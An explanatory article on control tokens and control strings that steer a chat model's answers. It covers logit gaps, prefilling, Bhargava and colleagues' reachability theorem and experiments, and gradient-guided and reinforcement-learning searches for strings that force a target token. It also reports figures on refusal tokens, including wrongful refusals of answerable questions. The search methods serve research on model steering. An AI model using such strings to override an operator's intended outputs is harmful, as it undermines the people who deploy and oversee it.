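# Control tokens: short strings that steer a chat model's answer format or yes/no output, and how to measure their effect

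## What is a control token?

A control token is a single token that shifts a chat model's output toward a target when added to a prompt. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of a word. The target may be one word, such as "Yes", or a format, such as a numbered list. A short sequence of tokens with the same effect is called a control string. Some control strings are ordinary English, some look like gibberish, and others are special symbols that developers added to the model's vocabulary for this purpose.

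Ordinary English words can have this effect. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models for one-word Yes or No answers about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's preference for one would cancel out. The models answered yes 48% of the time to questions like "Is Luna the better choice?", 68% to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?", and 41% to "Luna is the better choice, right?" Changing "maybe" to "right" therefore lowered the yes rate by 27 percentage points.

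The comparison with the plain question is harder to interpret because the word order changes along with the ending. An effect of this kind is also always relative to a baseline prompt, so the result depends on which plain question one picks. "Should I go with Luna?" drew 71% agreement, and the matching "right?" version drew 17 points less. When the prompt listed both names, "right?" made almost no difference on average.

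### From a prompt to a probability

A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. A chat template, a small script that comes with the model, converts the conversation into this form. It puts a hidden marker before each turn to show whether it belongs to the system instructions, the user or the assistant, and usually another where the turn ends. For many models, it finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*. Templates differ even between chat models built on the same underlying model, so two models can receive the same message with quite different markers around it.

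Given the run of tokens, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. That is a lot of scores: Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, put the vocabulary at 30,000 tokens for the Llama family of models and 65,536 for Falcon. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

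P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the software chooses. At T = 1 the logits go in unchanged. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between them and a higher one flattens them. As T approaches zero the top-scoring token takes all the probability. This limiting case is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

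At any temperature above zero, the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The finished reply is called a completion, and running the same prompt again may produce a different one. Parikh drew four completions per prompt at temperature 1.0.

### Yes against No

When a reply has to be Yes or No, its first token settles the matter, and the answer becomes a contest between two logits. Call the difference between them the logit gap: the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". Considering those two tokens alone, at temperature 1, softmax reduces to

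P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

A gap of zero gives 50%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of Yes against No by e, about 2.7, so a string that adds two points multiplies the odds by about 7.4 wherever the gap started. The effect on the percentage is another matter:

| Gap without the string | Gap with the string | P(Yes) without | P(Yes) with |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 27% | 73% |
| −4 | −2 | 1.8% | 12% |
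| −8 | −6 | 0.03% | 0.25% |

All three rows show the same two-point push. At a gap of −8, "No" is about 3,000 times as likely as "Yes". The push divides those odds by 7.4, which still leaves "No" about 400 times as likely. A one-point push from −8 does even less, raising "Yes" from 0.03% to 0.09%. The slope of P(Yes) is P × (1 − P), which peaks at 25 percentage points per point of gap when "Yes" and "No" are equally likely and drops to almost nothing when either is nearly certain.

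Temperature divides the gap, so it changes how much a given shift affects the answer. At T = 0.5, moving the gap from −1 to +1 raises the probability of "Yes" from 12% to 88%. Under greedy decoding, the same move changes the output from never "Yes" to always "Yes", while moving the gap from −8 to −6 changes no answers.

Large gaps are normal, at least on simple questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked open-weight models pairs of questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong wrote the model's first answer for it, Yes in one run and No in the other, so that the two conversations differed in exactly one token. Across 19 instruction-tuned models, when the second question was asked alone, the model gave one answer at least 99% probability in about two thirds of the test pairs, which corresponds to a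 gap of 4.6 or more in one direction or the other. In two of the smaller models the median gaps were 8.8 and 13.0 points, so the −8 in the table is not unusual. Changing the one token still moved P(Yes) by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the 22 models tested, and by 71 points in the remaining one.

Several tokens can spell the same answer, so to measure the gap Armstrong added up the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes", with and without a leading space, and compared the total with that of the same variants of "No". The result can also depend on the choice of answer words. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, added unrelated Wikipedia passages to questions about pictures. On one benchmark the passages pushed LLaVA-1.5-7B toward "No" when the permitted answers were Yes and No, and toward "True" when they were True and False. This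 is a reason to distrust any claim that a string makes a model "more agreeable" if the evidence comes from a single pair of words.

The gap also has to be measured where the answer begins, which may not be the first token of the reply. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) describes a prompt that ends with the cue "tool:" and expects the name of a tool next. When the same prompt is sent through a chat template, the reply tends to repeat the cue before giving the answer, so a measurement at the first token comes too early. Markers and whitespace can also come before the answer, and *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) skips both to reach the first token that carries meaning.

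### How an opening fixes the format

A longer reply is a chain of these contests, and every token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of a reply into two factors:

P(opening, rest | prompt) = P(opening | prompt) × P(rest | prompt, opening)

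A control string that changes only the first factor can change the whole reply. If the reply opens with "1.", a list item is likely to follow, and then "2.". Three backticks open a code block, and code tends to follow. If the reply opens with the bare answer "Paris", the model may then write only the marker that ends its turn. Developers use this by writing the opening themselves, which is called prefilling. In an example from Hugging Face, the developer starts the reply with an opening brace and a "name" field, and the model continues in JSON, a standard data format.

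Wang and colleagues measured how the opening words of a reply affect the rest of it in base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. When Olmo-3-7B began its reply with "Answer", it gave a short answer. When it began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it wrote out its reasoning at length, and its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%. The effect also depended on where the word appeared. In a test of position, the model scored 69–71% with "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, 23–30% with it at the start of the third to sixth, and 38% with no insertion.

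These figures may not apply to chat models, since later training changes which openings a model favours. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the probability of the "Okay" opening in Olmo-3-7B from 0.14 to 0.65. But the first position is still useful for predicting what follows in a chat model's response. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) uses the probabilities of the first token to predict whether the response will be a refusal, a greeting, a thank-you or an ordinary answer.

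### Instructions, trained tokens and searched strings

A person who wants a "Yes" can write "answer yes". This plain instruction works through its meaning, so a paraphrase should work about as well. Parikh's "maybe?" is close to a plain instruction because a human reader can see how it changes the request, even though it doesn't tell the model to do anything.

A control string found by search need not mean anything. A program tries many token sequences and keeps those that raise the target output's score. Bhargava and colleagues searched for sequences of at most ten tokens to place before a snippet of Wikipedia text. In over 97% of cases, they found one that made the snippet's true next token the model's most probable next token. Nobody trained the model to respond to these sequences. The effect is an unintended result of its weights and may not occur in another model.

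Developers create a trained control token by deliberately pairing a token with a behaviour throughout the training data. Almost any token can be used. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of Olmo's training data and retrained the model. Before the change, opening a reply with "Chicken" gave 2.4% accuracy on the mathematics problems, mostly because the model wrote about chickens instead. After retraining, it gave 37.2%, about the same as "Okay" in the same retrained model (38.3%).

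### Refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used this method to make a model's refusals adjustable. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on conversations in which every assistant reply began with one of two new tokens, "refuse" if the reply declined the request and "respond" if it answered. The refused requests include dangerous ones, but also questions that have a false premise, leave out necessary information, or ask about events after the model's training data ends. The trained model writes one of the two tokens before anything else, and the probability of the refuse token at that position indicates how strongly the model leans toward declining.

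The operator then picks a threshold between 0 and 1, and the software inserts the refuse token whenever its probability exceeds the threshold. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a question about when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. At a low threshold, the reply is that H. G. Wells wrote the book, while at a high threshold, the reply is that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

With only the refuse and respond tokens considered, the refuse token's probability exceeds a threshold T exactly when the logit gap (its logit minus the respond token's) exceeds ln(T / (1 − T)). A threshold of 0.1 lowers the required gap from zero to about −2.2. The operator can get the same result under greedy decoding by adding 2.2 to the refuse token's logit, an adjustment known as a logit bias.

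Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refuse tokens, one for each category of question. Setting a threshold of 0.1 for two of the categories raised refusals in those categories from 85% to 90% and from 86% to 94%, while wrongful refusals of answerable questions rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single refuse token for all categories, the same threshold raised wrongful refusals from 13% to 23%.

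Even when a model is trained to use a control token, the rest of its reply may not match the token. After a refuse token, a second language model classified 1,019 replies as refusals and 29 as answers. After a respond token, it classified 277 replies as answers and 46 as refusals, a mismatch of about 14%. Many of the 29 replies were hybrids, in which the model said it had no opinions and then answered the question anyway.

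### A reasoning switch in current use

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers need a way to turn this on and off. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, the documentation for a family of open-weight models, specifies a "think" token for this. If the system instructions contain the token, the model writes its reasoning in a separately marked block and then answers.

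Leaving the token out turns reasoning off in the smaller Gemma 4 models, but the larger ones occasionally start a reasoning block anyway. Google's *Thinking mode in Gemma* shows that, for models of 12 billion parameters and up, the template addresses this by beginning the reply with an empty reasoning block. This is another use of prefilling. Because the text already contains a finished reasoning block, the model is likely to continue with the answer. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows the same empty block in the template of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. Some Qwen3 models also accept typed commands that switch reasoning off or back on mid-conversation, and Qwen's documentation specifies that the model follows the most recent command.

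Gemma 4 has no trained setting between thinking on and thinking off. Google suggests an ordinary written instruction to think less, which cut reasoning tokens by about 20% in its tests. It cautions that no single wording is best because the model had no specific training on such instructions.

Anyone testing a control string on a model with a reasoning switch has to record whether reasoning was on. If it was, the reply starts with reasoning, and the "Yes" or "No" may come hundreds of tokens later, after text that the string may also have changed.

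## Why can a meaningless string change the next token, and how far?

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and does arithmetic on the vectors, so a control string can work without meaning anything. The string changes the next token whenever it shifts the results enough to give a different token the highest score. How far a short string can shift the results is harder to determine. Bhargava and colleagues studied this by proving a theorem about one part of a model and running experiments on whole models.

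### From added tokens to the logit gap

The model looks up each token's vector in a table it learned in training. The table has a row for every token in the vocabulary, so gibberish gets vectors just as a sentence does. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, write out the steps for a GPT-style model. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, and then a small neural network transforms the vector at each position separately. Before each step, the model rescales the vectors to a standard size. It then adds the step's output to the vectors from before the rescaling, which is called a residual connection.

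Attention is the step that carries information from one position to another, so a string has to act through it. At every position, the model multiplies the vector by three learned matrices, W_q, W_key and W_v, to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position j up to i. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) Dividing by the square root of d_key, the number of entries in a key, gives a score, and the scores become weights through the same softmax function that turns logits into probabilities:

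weight of j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of every position up to i)

The output of the step is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the last position gives each of ten prompt tokens an attention score of 0. Since exp(0) is 1, each gets a tenth of the weight. A control token that also scores 0 changes little, because it takes only one eleventh. If it scores 2 instead, it takes 7.4 parts out of 17.4, or 42%, leaving 58% for the original ten. Its value vector then contributes heavily to the output, and the other tokens contribute less. The score depends on how well the control token's key lines up with the query, and the two can line up well even if the token means nothing to a human reader.

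In a chat prompt, the last position usually holds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The vector there after the final layer is the hidden state h. As Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, point out, this state alone determines the prediction of the next token, and earlier positions matter only through their effect on it. Each token in the vocabulary also has an output vector w, and its logit is the dot product w · h. The logit gap is therefore

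gap = (w_Yes − w_No) · h

Here is an example with three numbers per vector instead of thousands. Let w_Yes − w_No be (1, −2, 0.5) and h be (−1, 0.5, 2). The gap is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the chance of "Yes" is 27% if only the two answers count. A string that moves h to (0, 0, 2) raises the gap to +1 and the chance to 73%. Another string might move h twice as far, to (1, 1.5, 2), and leave the gap at −1. The change in the gap depends only on how far h moves along the direction that separates "Yes" from "No".

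Almost any added token moves h at least slightly. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts never give the same final hidden state, and that ordinary training preserves this. The difference between the two states is a real-analytic function of the weights, a type of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A random draw of weights has zero probability of landing in that set. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with matching states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to the output probabilities.

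These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. The proofs also set no minimum size for the change, so a shift in the tenth decimal place would satisfy them. Most random strings probably have little effect on any particular pair of answers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so only around 1.6% of a random change in h would fall along the Yes-No direction. Real changes in h aren't random, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests why anyone who wants a strong string has to search for one.

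### Reachable outputs

Bhargava and colleagues take their vocabulary from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how an input signal can steer a system such as an autopilot. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider use of these ideas, including edits to a model's weights and interventions in its internal activations. For prompting, the starting state x₀ is the text the experimenter may not change, the control input u is the string, and y is the output. Bhargava and colleagues put u before x₀ and use greedy decoding, so the same input always gives the same output.

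An output y is reachable from x₀ if at least one string u makes the model produce it immediately after the combined text. Writing the desired output into the text by hand doesn't count. The reachable set is the collection of all outputs reachable from x₀, and R^k(x₀) is the smaller set reachable with strings of at most k tokens. A model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text. Nobody can test that directly, because there are endlessly many texts and outputs, so Bhargava and colleagues define a version that one can estimate from data. Given a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), a model is k-ε controllable if

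Pr[ y is not in R^k(x₀) ] ≤ ε

for a pair drawn at random from the dataset. If k is 10 and ε is 0.03, then for at least 97% of the pairs there is some string of ten tokens or fewer that produces the target. Neither number means much without the dataset, since the same model can have a small ε for one set of targets and a large one for another.

The definition also leaves out margins. In a contest between Yes and No, a string that moves the gap from −0.1 to +0.1 makes "Yes" reachable, while one that moves it from −8 to −1 does not, even though it shifts the gap 35 times as far. With a full vocabulary, even the top token may be fairly improbable, so at temperature 1 it would appear in only a small share of completions. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) raises a similar concern about an earlier controllability proof by Soatto and colleagues, that a state reachable in theory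 can have negligible probability in practice.

### The Self-Attention Control Theorem

The theorem in Bhargava and colleagues' paper concerns a single attention layer. The context, meaning the fixed text, supplies m vectors, and the string supplies k more. For each context position, someone specifies a target vector that the layer should output. The theorem gives a condition under which no string of k tokens can produce those targets:

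‖Y⊥_i‖ > k × (e^α / g_i) × σ_v × M_u

If the inequality holds at even one context position i, the target is unreachable. The symbols are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ‖Y⊥_i‖ | Take the layer's output at position i with no string present, and keep only the part at right angles to the target vector there. This is the length of that part. |
| k | The number of control tokens |
| M_u, M_x | The length of the longest control-token vector and of the longest context-token vector |
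| σ_q, σ_key, σ_v | The most that the matrices W_q, W_key and W_v can stretch any vector (their largest singular values) |
| α | σ_q × σ_key × M_u × M_x / √d_key, an upper limit on the score that a context position can give a control token |
| g_i | The sum of exp(score) over the m context tokens, using the query at position i |

The proof splits the layer's output at position i into a part from the context and a part from the string. To produce the target exactly, the string's part must cancel the component of the context's part that is perpendicular to the target. Before normalisation, the context tokens have a total weight of g_i and each of the k control tokens has a weight of at most e^α, so the string can outweigh the context by a factor of at most k × e^α / g_i. Each control token's value vector has a length of at most σ_v × M_u. Multiplying this length by that factor gives the longest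 perpendicular component the string could cancel. If the context's component is longer, the string can't produce the target exactly.

This also explains why the bound grows with k. Each extra token can add another e^α to the string's side, while g_i stays the same. The string's own contribution levels off at σ_v × M_u because attention weights sum to one. But a longer string also takes weight from the context, which leaves less to cancel, so the ratio between the two sides keeps rising in proportion to k.

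Suppose g_i is 20, and α and σ_v × M_u are both 1. Each control token then adds e/20, or about 0.136, to the right-hand side. If the sideways component has length 0.5, the theorem rules out every string of up to three tokens, because the limit at three tokens is 0.41. At four tokens the limit is 0.54, so the theorem no longer rules the target out, but a four-token string that reaches it may not exist.

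Longer contexts should be harder to steer, because g_i is in the denominator and has a term for every context token. (A remark in the paper's appendix suggests that a larger g_i may make targets easier to reach, but the inequality implies the opposite.) *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes the same effect for learned prefixes, which are vectors that training adjusts directly and that need not match any token. These prefixes have little weight in the attention output when the input is much longer than they are. A ten-token string may therefore have less effect in a chat prompt with a long system instruction than in front of one sentence. This is only a tendency, because a control token with a score of 7 outweighs a thousand context tokens with scores of 0.

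The limit is also likely to be loose, because it assumes the worst possible alignment of queries and keys, and α is in an exponent. If the highest score real tokens achieve is 2 and α is 10, the theorem allows each control token about 3,000 times the weight it could actually have. Bhargava and colleagues say the limit is loose when a matrix has a few very large singular values and many small ones. They do not calculate the limit for the models in their experiments, so it is unclear whether the theorem rules out any output of practical interest.

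### From one layer to a whole model

Even a tight bound on one layer would leave most of the question unanswered. The theorem concerns reaching an exact vector at every context position, whereas producing a token only requires its logit to be the highest, which many hidden states satisfy. For "Yes" to have a higher logit than "No", h only has to be in the correct half of the space, on one side of a plane through the origin. A string may therefore miss a specified vector and still change the answer.

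The rest of the model matters too. Jiang and Haghtalab study whether a network is surjective, meaning that every output vector has some input that produces it. They prove that an attention layer by itself does not, in general, have this property, which agrees with the idea that attention alone has unreachable outputs. Adding the residual connection and rescaling the input beforehand changes the result. Such a layer computes

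output = f(N(x)) + x

where N rescales the input x and f is the attention step or the small network. Because N(x) has limited size, f(N(x)) does as well. To produce a desired output y, one needs an x that equals y − f(N(x)). The right-hand side always stays inside a ball of fixed size around the origin, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. That point is the required x. Stacking such layers preserves the property.

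This removes an obstacle in principle, but it doesn't show that a control string can produce every output. The proof allows any vector at any position, including those that hold the user's question. An experimenter using a control string can change only k positions and must fill each from a fixed list of tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their results assume direct control over the input vectors, which users of deployed models typically lack.

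Output vectors and training also limit what a string can do. A model has far more tokens than its hidden state h has dimensions, and if one token's output vector lies inside the region that other tokens' vectors enclose, no hidden state can give that token the highest logit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) discusses this problem, known as the softmax bottleneck, and cites evidence that models can still usually predict every token. When only two tokens with different output vectors are compared, either can win, because each has the higher logit on one side of the plane where their logits are equal.

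*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers the harder goal of making a model match a whole probability distribution. Training fixes how the model updates its internal state as it reads, and this restricts what any sequence of tokens can do. For example, if a predictor is trained on flips of coins whose biases vary uniformly, no prompt can make it an ideal predictor for a world with only two kinds of coin. Replacing the tokens with freely adjustable vectors helps only partly. Bhargava and colleagues tested a much weaker requirement, that a chosen token be the most likely next token in one context.

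### What the experiments found

The experiments used Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, with starting texts from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The target was always a single next token. For each pair of text and target, a program searched for a one-token string, then strings of two, three, four, six, eight and ten tokens, and stopped at the first success. Three sets of targets gave very different results.

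| Target token | Model | Pairs tested | Reached with at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.2% |
| | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.6% |
| | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.0% |
| Each of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 (25 texts) | 89.4% |
| | Llama-7b | 1,875 (25 texts) | 85.5% |
| | Falcon-40b | 750 (10 texts) | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.4% |

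The true-token result is the best known but is weak evidence of steering. The true next word in an encyclopedia article is presumably often already the model's first choice or close to it, and the 97% includes those cases. The starting texts were also only 8 to 32 tokens long.

The test with the 75 most likely tokens avoids most of this problem. Only one of the 75 can already be in first place, so nearly all of the successes are real changes in the output. For an average text, between 64 and 67 different tokens could come first, each with its own string. Finding a string that produces a particular answer is therefore weak evidence of which answer the model favours, because strings usually exist for many competing answers. The test's weakness is that its 1,875 pairs come from just 25 passages, so they are much less informative than 1,875 independent cases would be.

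When the targets came from the whole vocabulary, the program reached 46.43% of them on Falcon-7b. With 616 pairs, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way. Some tokens near the bottom of the model's ranking moved to first place with four control tokens or fewer. Among the targets the program reached, low-ranked tokens needed about as many control tokens as high-ranked ones.

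In the other tests, too, the target's initial probability poorly predicted how long a string was needed, although targets that were already likely never needed a long one. This fits the explanation of hidden states above. A token's initial rank depends on where h starts, but success also depends on the directions in which the available strings can move h.

In the true-token test, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly linearly as the string length k rose, so each additional token removed a similar fraction of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this continues beyond the lengths and texts they tried.

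All the percentages in these experiments are lower bounds on what is reachable, because a failed search usually doesn't prove that no string works. A success is conclusive, since anyone with the model can run the string. The program tried every possible string only at a length of one token. At four tokens and above, each search tested about 26,000 candidates per length, while Falcon's vocabulary allows roughly 10^48 strings of ten tokens. A better search could therefore reach many of the 54% of vocabulary-wide targets that the program missed. The theorem can't be used to rule this out or confirm it, because it covers only one layer.

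### Do the results carry over to chat models?

The Falcon and Llama models in these experiments were 2023 models that continue text. In a chat model, the template puts its own markers between the string and the answer, and the prompt is often much longer. Training on questions and answers can also produce large gaps between yes and no, as Armstrong's measurements showed. The weak link between a token's initial probability and the length of the string needed to produce it suggests that a large gap need not be an obstacle, but Bhargava and colleagues didn't test this on chat models.

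The program fitted a new string to every pair, so the 97% means that some string works for almost every text. It is not the success rate of a single string, and it could be just as high if each string worked on only one text. A universal string must work for almost every text, which is a much stronger condition, and the experiments don't estimate how often that happens.

Targets longer than one token raise a similar difficulty. To produce an exact ten-token reply, the same string has to make the right token the most likely at ten consecutive steps, and each new token changes the hidden state for the next. We therefore can't predict the success rate for the whole reply by simply multiplying the rates for single tokens. A format such as a numbered list may be easier to produce than an exact reply, since the first token often determines much of what follows.

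Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiments on current chat models. In *GenCtrl*, the closest recent work on the theory, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) define reachable and controllable sets for dialogue and estimate them by sampling, with statistical guarantees. They asked SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B for stories with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the user message included the story's score and whether it was too formal or too informal. They began the conversations with various unrelated openings, and counted a level as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of them.

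When the first request contained no examples, none of the three models could reach the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models often overshot, even though the feedback gave both the requested score and the actual one. The results also varied by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and strings of a set length, but poor at matching the requested formality. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is "fragile".

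This does not contradict the high percentages from 2023. Cheng and colleagues found some outputs uncontrollable because ordinary requests and feedback did not reliably produce them, but a searched string might still produce them. Their study does show that a model can fail to give an output on request even when that output is within its range. In tests of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality range, but even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for scores chosen at random.

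Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Prompts* that system prompts unrelated to the task can steer models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters across whole benchmarks. Each prompt had to work on many questions, including questions not used in the search, which is closer to a universal string than anything in the 2023 experiments. But these prompts were readable instructions about matters such as tone and persona, so the paper leaves open how often a few meaningless tokens could do the same.

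## How are such strings found?

Someone looking for a control string starts with a target, such as "Yes", and a set of prompts, and decides where in each prompt the string will go. The remaining task is to choose the tokens. If x₁ to x_n are the prompts, the best string s of at most k tokens is the one that maximises

J(s) = (1/n) × Σ_i log P(target | x_i, s)

This is the average log-probability of the target over the prompts, measured where the answer begins. For a target of several tokens, such as the opening of a numbered list, log P is the sum of each token's log-probability given the target tokens before it.

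The logarithm affects which strings score well. Moving the logit gap from −8 to −6 adds 2.0 to log P(Yes), while moving it from −1 to +1 adds only 1.0, even though only the second move makes "Yes" the likelier answer. A search program can therefore improve the score on prompts where the target is still very unlikely. But a string can also raise J a great deal without flipping any answers, so flips need to be counted separately.

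A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, three-token strings. A computer that tested 1,000 of them per second on a single prompt would need about 4,000 years. Testing every one-token string would take less than a minute. A greedy search fixes each token before searching for the next, which cuts the work for three tokens to 150,000 tests, but it can miss tokens that only work together. Bhargava and colleagues got their best results with a greedy method for strings of up to three tokens and a gradient-guided one for longer strings. They describe most search methods as a loop that proposes new strings, tests them and keeps the best, with the methods differing mainly in how they propose strings.

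### Trying ordinary phrases

The simplest way is to write a list of phrases and test each one. This requires only the model's replies, so it works with any chat service. Testing each of 50 phrases four times on each of 100 prompts takes 20,000 short replies. The strings are ordinary language because a person wrote them.

People are bad at guessing which wording will work. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested three handwritten prompts that meant much the same thing. Each asked GPT-2-xl, a 2019 model, to turn negative reviews into positive ones or vice versa. The prompts scored 62, 51 and 47 out of 100 on a measure that combined meaning, style and fluency.

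Programs can extend the list by paraphrasing or editing what a person wrote. In the same paper, one such program, GrIPS, averaged 69% accuracy on seven text-classification tasks, about the same as short handwritten prompts. These programs stay close to human wording, which keeps the search small but leaves out nearly all possible strings.

### Gradient-guided swaps

A program with access to the model's weights can estimate which tokens are worth testing. A token's embedding is its vector in the model's lookup table. The gradient of J with respect to a control token's embedding gives the rate at which J changes as each entry of that vector changes. If the program replaces the old token with a new one, the first-order estimate of the gain is

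change in J ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇J

where e_new and e_old are the two embeddings and ∇J is the gradient at the old one. Since e_old is the same for every candidate, ranking the candidates only requires e_new · ∇J.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to guide a search. The search began with a placeholder token in every control position. At each step, it computed the estimate for every vocabulary token at one position and shortlisted the best 10 to 100. It then ran the model with each of these in place and kept the one that gave the highest probability. It used one batch of examples for the shortlist and another for the final choice, so a token was less likely to be chosen only because it suited one batch.

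Here is one swap with made-up numbers. The prompts are "Should I paint the shelf blue?" and "Is Tuesday a good day for laundry?", each followed by one control token, currently "the", with embedding (1, 0, 1). The model gives "Yes" a probability of 30% on both questions, so J is −1.2. The gradient is (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) for the shelf question and (0.2, 0.4, −0.3) for the laundry question. Their average, (0.4, 0.1, −0.1), is ∇J.

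Replacing "the" with "plus", whose embedding is (2, 1, 0), changes the vector by (1, 1, −1). The estimated gain is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The same calculation for three other tokens gives:

| New token | Embedding | Change from "the" | Estimated gain, shelf | Estimated gain, laundry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zinc | (3, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 1) | +1.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| plus | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, −1) | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
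| of | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| maybe | (0, 2, 1) | (−1, 2, 0) | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The program shortlists "zinc" and "plus" and runs the model with each. Suppose "zinc" raises J by only 0.05 and "plus" by 0.40. The program then swaps in "plus", and J rises to −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 45%.

The estimate for "zinc" was wrong because it extends the slope at "the" in a straight line, and "zinc" is further from "the" than "plus" is. On the shelf question, it even gives a log-probability of +0.1, which would mean a probability above 100%. The gradient is therefore only accurate enough for making a shortlist.

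*Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) uses a later version of the algorithm that picks the position at random and ignores any candidate that does no better than the current token. This prevents bad swaps, but the search can get stuck on a string that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens at once would.

Computing the shortlist takes about as much computation as running the model once forwards and once backwards. With a shortlist of 100, each step needs 100 forward runs per prompt instead of 50,000. One of Shin and colleagues' searches, which covered many combinations of settings, still took two days on eight graphics cards, and their models had only 110 million and 355 million parameters. The method needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on models available only through a chat service.

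The strings found this way mostly look like gibberish. Shin and colleagues searched for strings that improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank tasks. Their best string for judging film reviews with the model RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Placed between the review and the blank, it gave 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the handwritten "this movie was". Some of the words relate to films, but the string has no grammar. The search tends to find ungrammatical strings because J doesn't reward grammar and far more strings are ungrammatical than grammatical.

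The search program chooses tokens, but a chat window accepts text, so anyone who wants to type the string there also needs to check that it splits back into the same tokens. If the program chose "un" and "happy" as separate tokens, for example, the typed string might become the single token "unhappy" and have a different effect from the one the program measured.

### Reinforcement learning over prompts

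Deng and colleagues used trial and error instead of the target model's gradient. In their method, RLPrompt, a small network generates a string one token at a time. The target model receives the string along with an example, and a scoring rule turns its output into a reward. Training adjusts the small network so that it generates high-reward strings more often. The small network is distilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, plus about 3 million added parameters, and only the added ones are trained. Gradients run through this network only, so the method doesn't need access to the target model's weights.

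Rewards are hard to compare across prompts. If the model already says "Yes" 90% of the time to one question and 5% to another, a string's raw reward mostly reflects which question it was tested on. For their text-rewriting task, Deng and colleagues therefore compared each string only with other strings on the same input, subtracting the average reward for that input and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, training often collapsed unless they rescaled the rewards another way.

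The method doesn't need the target model's gradient, but it needs many more trials. A search for a five-token string tried 16 strings at each of 12,000 steps, or 192,000 in total, and computed each string's reward from all the training examples. With the 32 examples of a two-class task, that comes to about six million runs of the target model. This took about four hours for RoBERTa-large on one graphics card, and the text-rewriting searches took between 10 hours and a day. Deng and colleagues present the method as suitable for paid services, where six million requests could be expensive, but they tested it only on models they could run themselves.

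In Deng and colleagues' comparison, RLPrompt averaged 76% on the seven classification tasks and AutoPrompt 57%. Both had only 16 training examples per class, which they consider too few for AutoPrompt's approximate gradients. The amount of data does seem to matter a lot, since AutoPrompt reached 75% on the film reviews in this test, compared with the 91% that Shin and colleagues reported with the full training set. The 19-point difference between the two methods on small datasets is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare with more training data.

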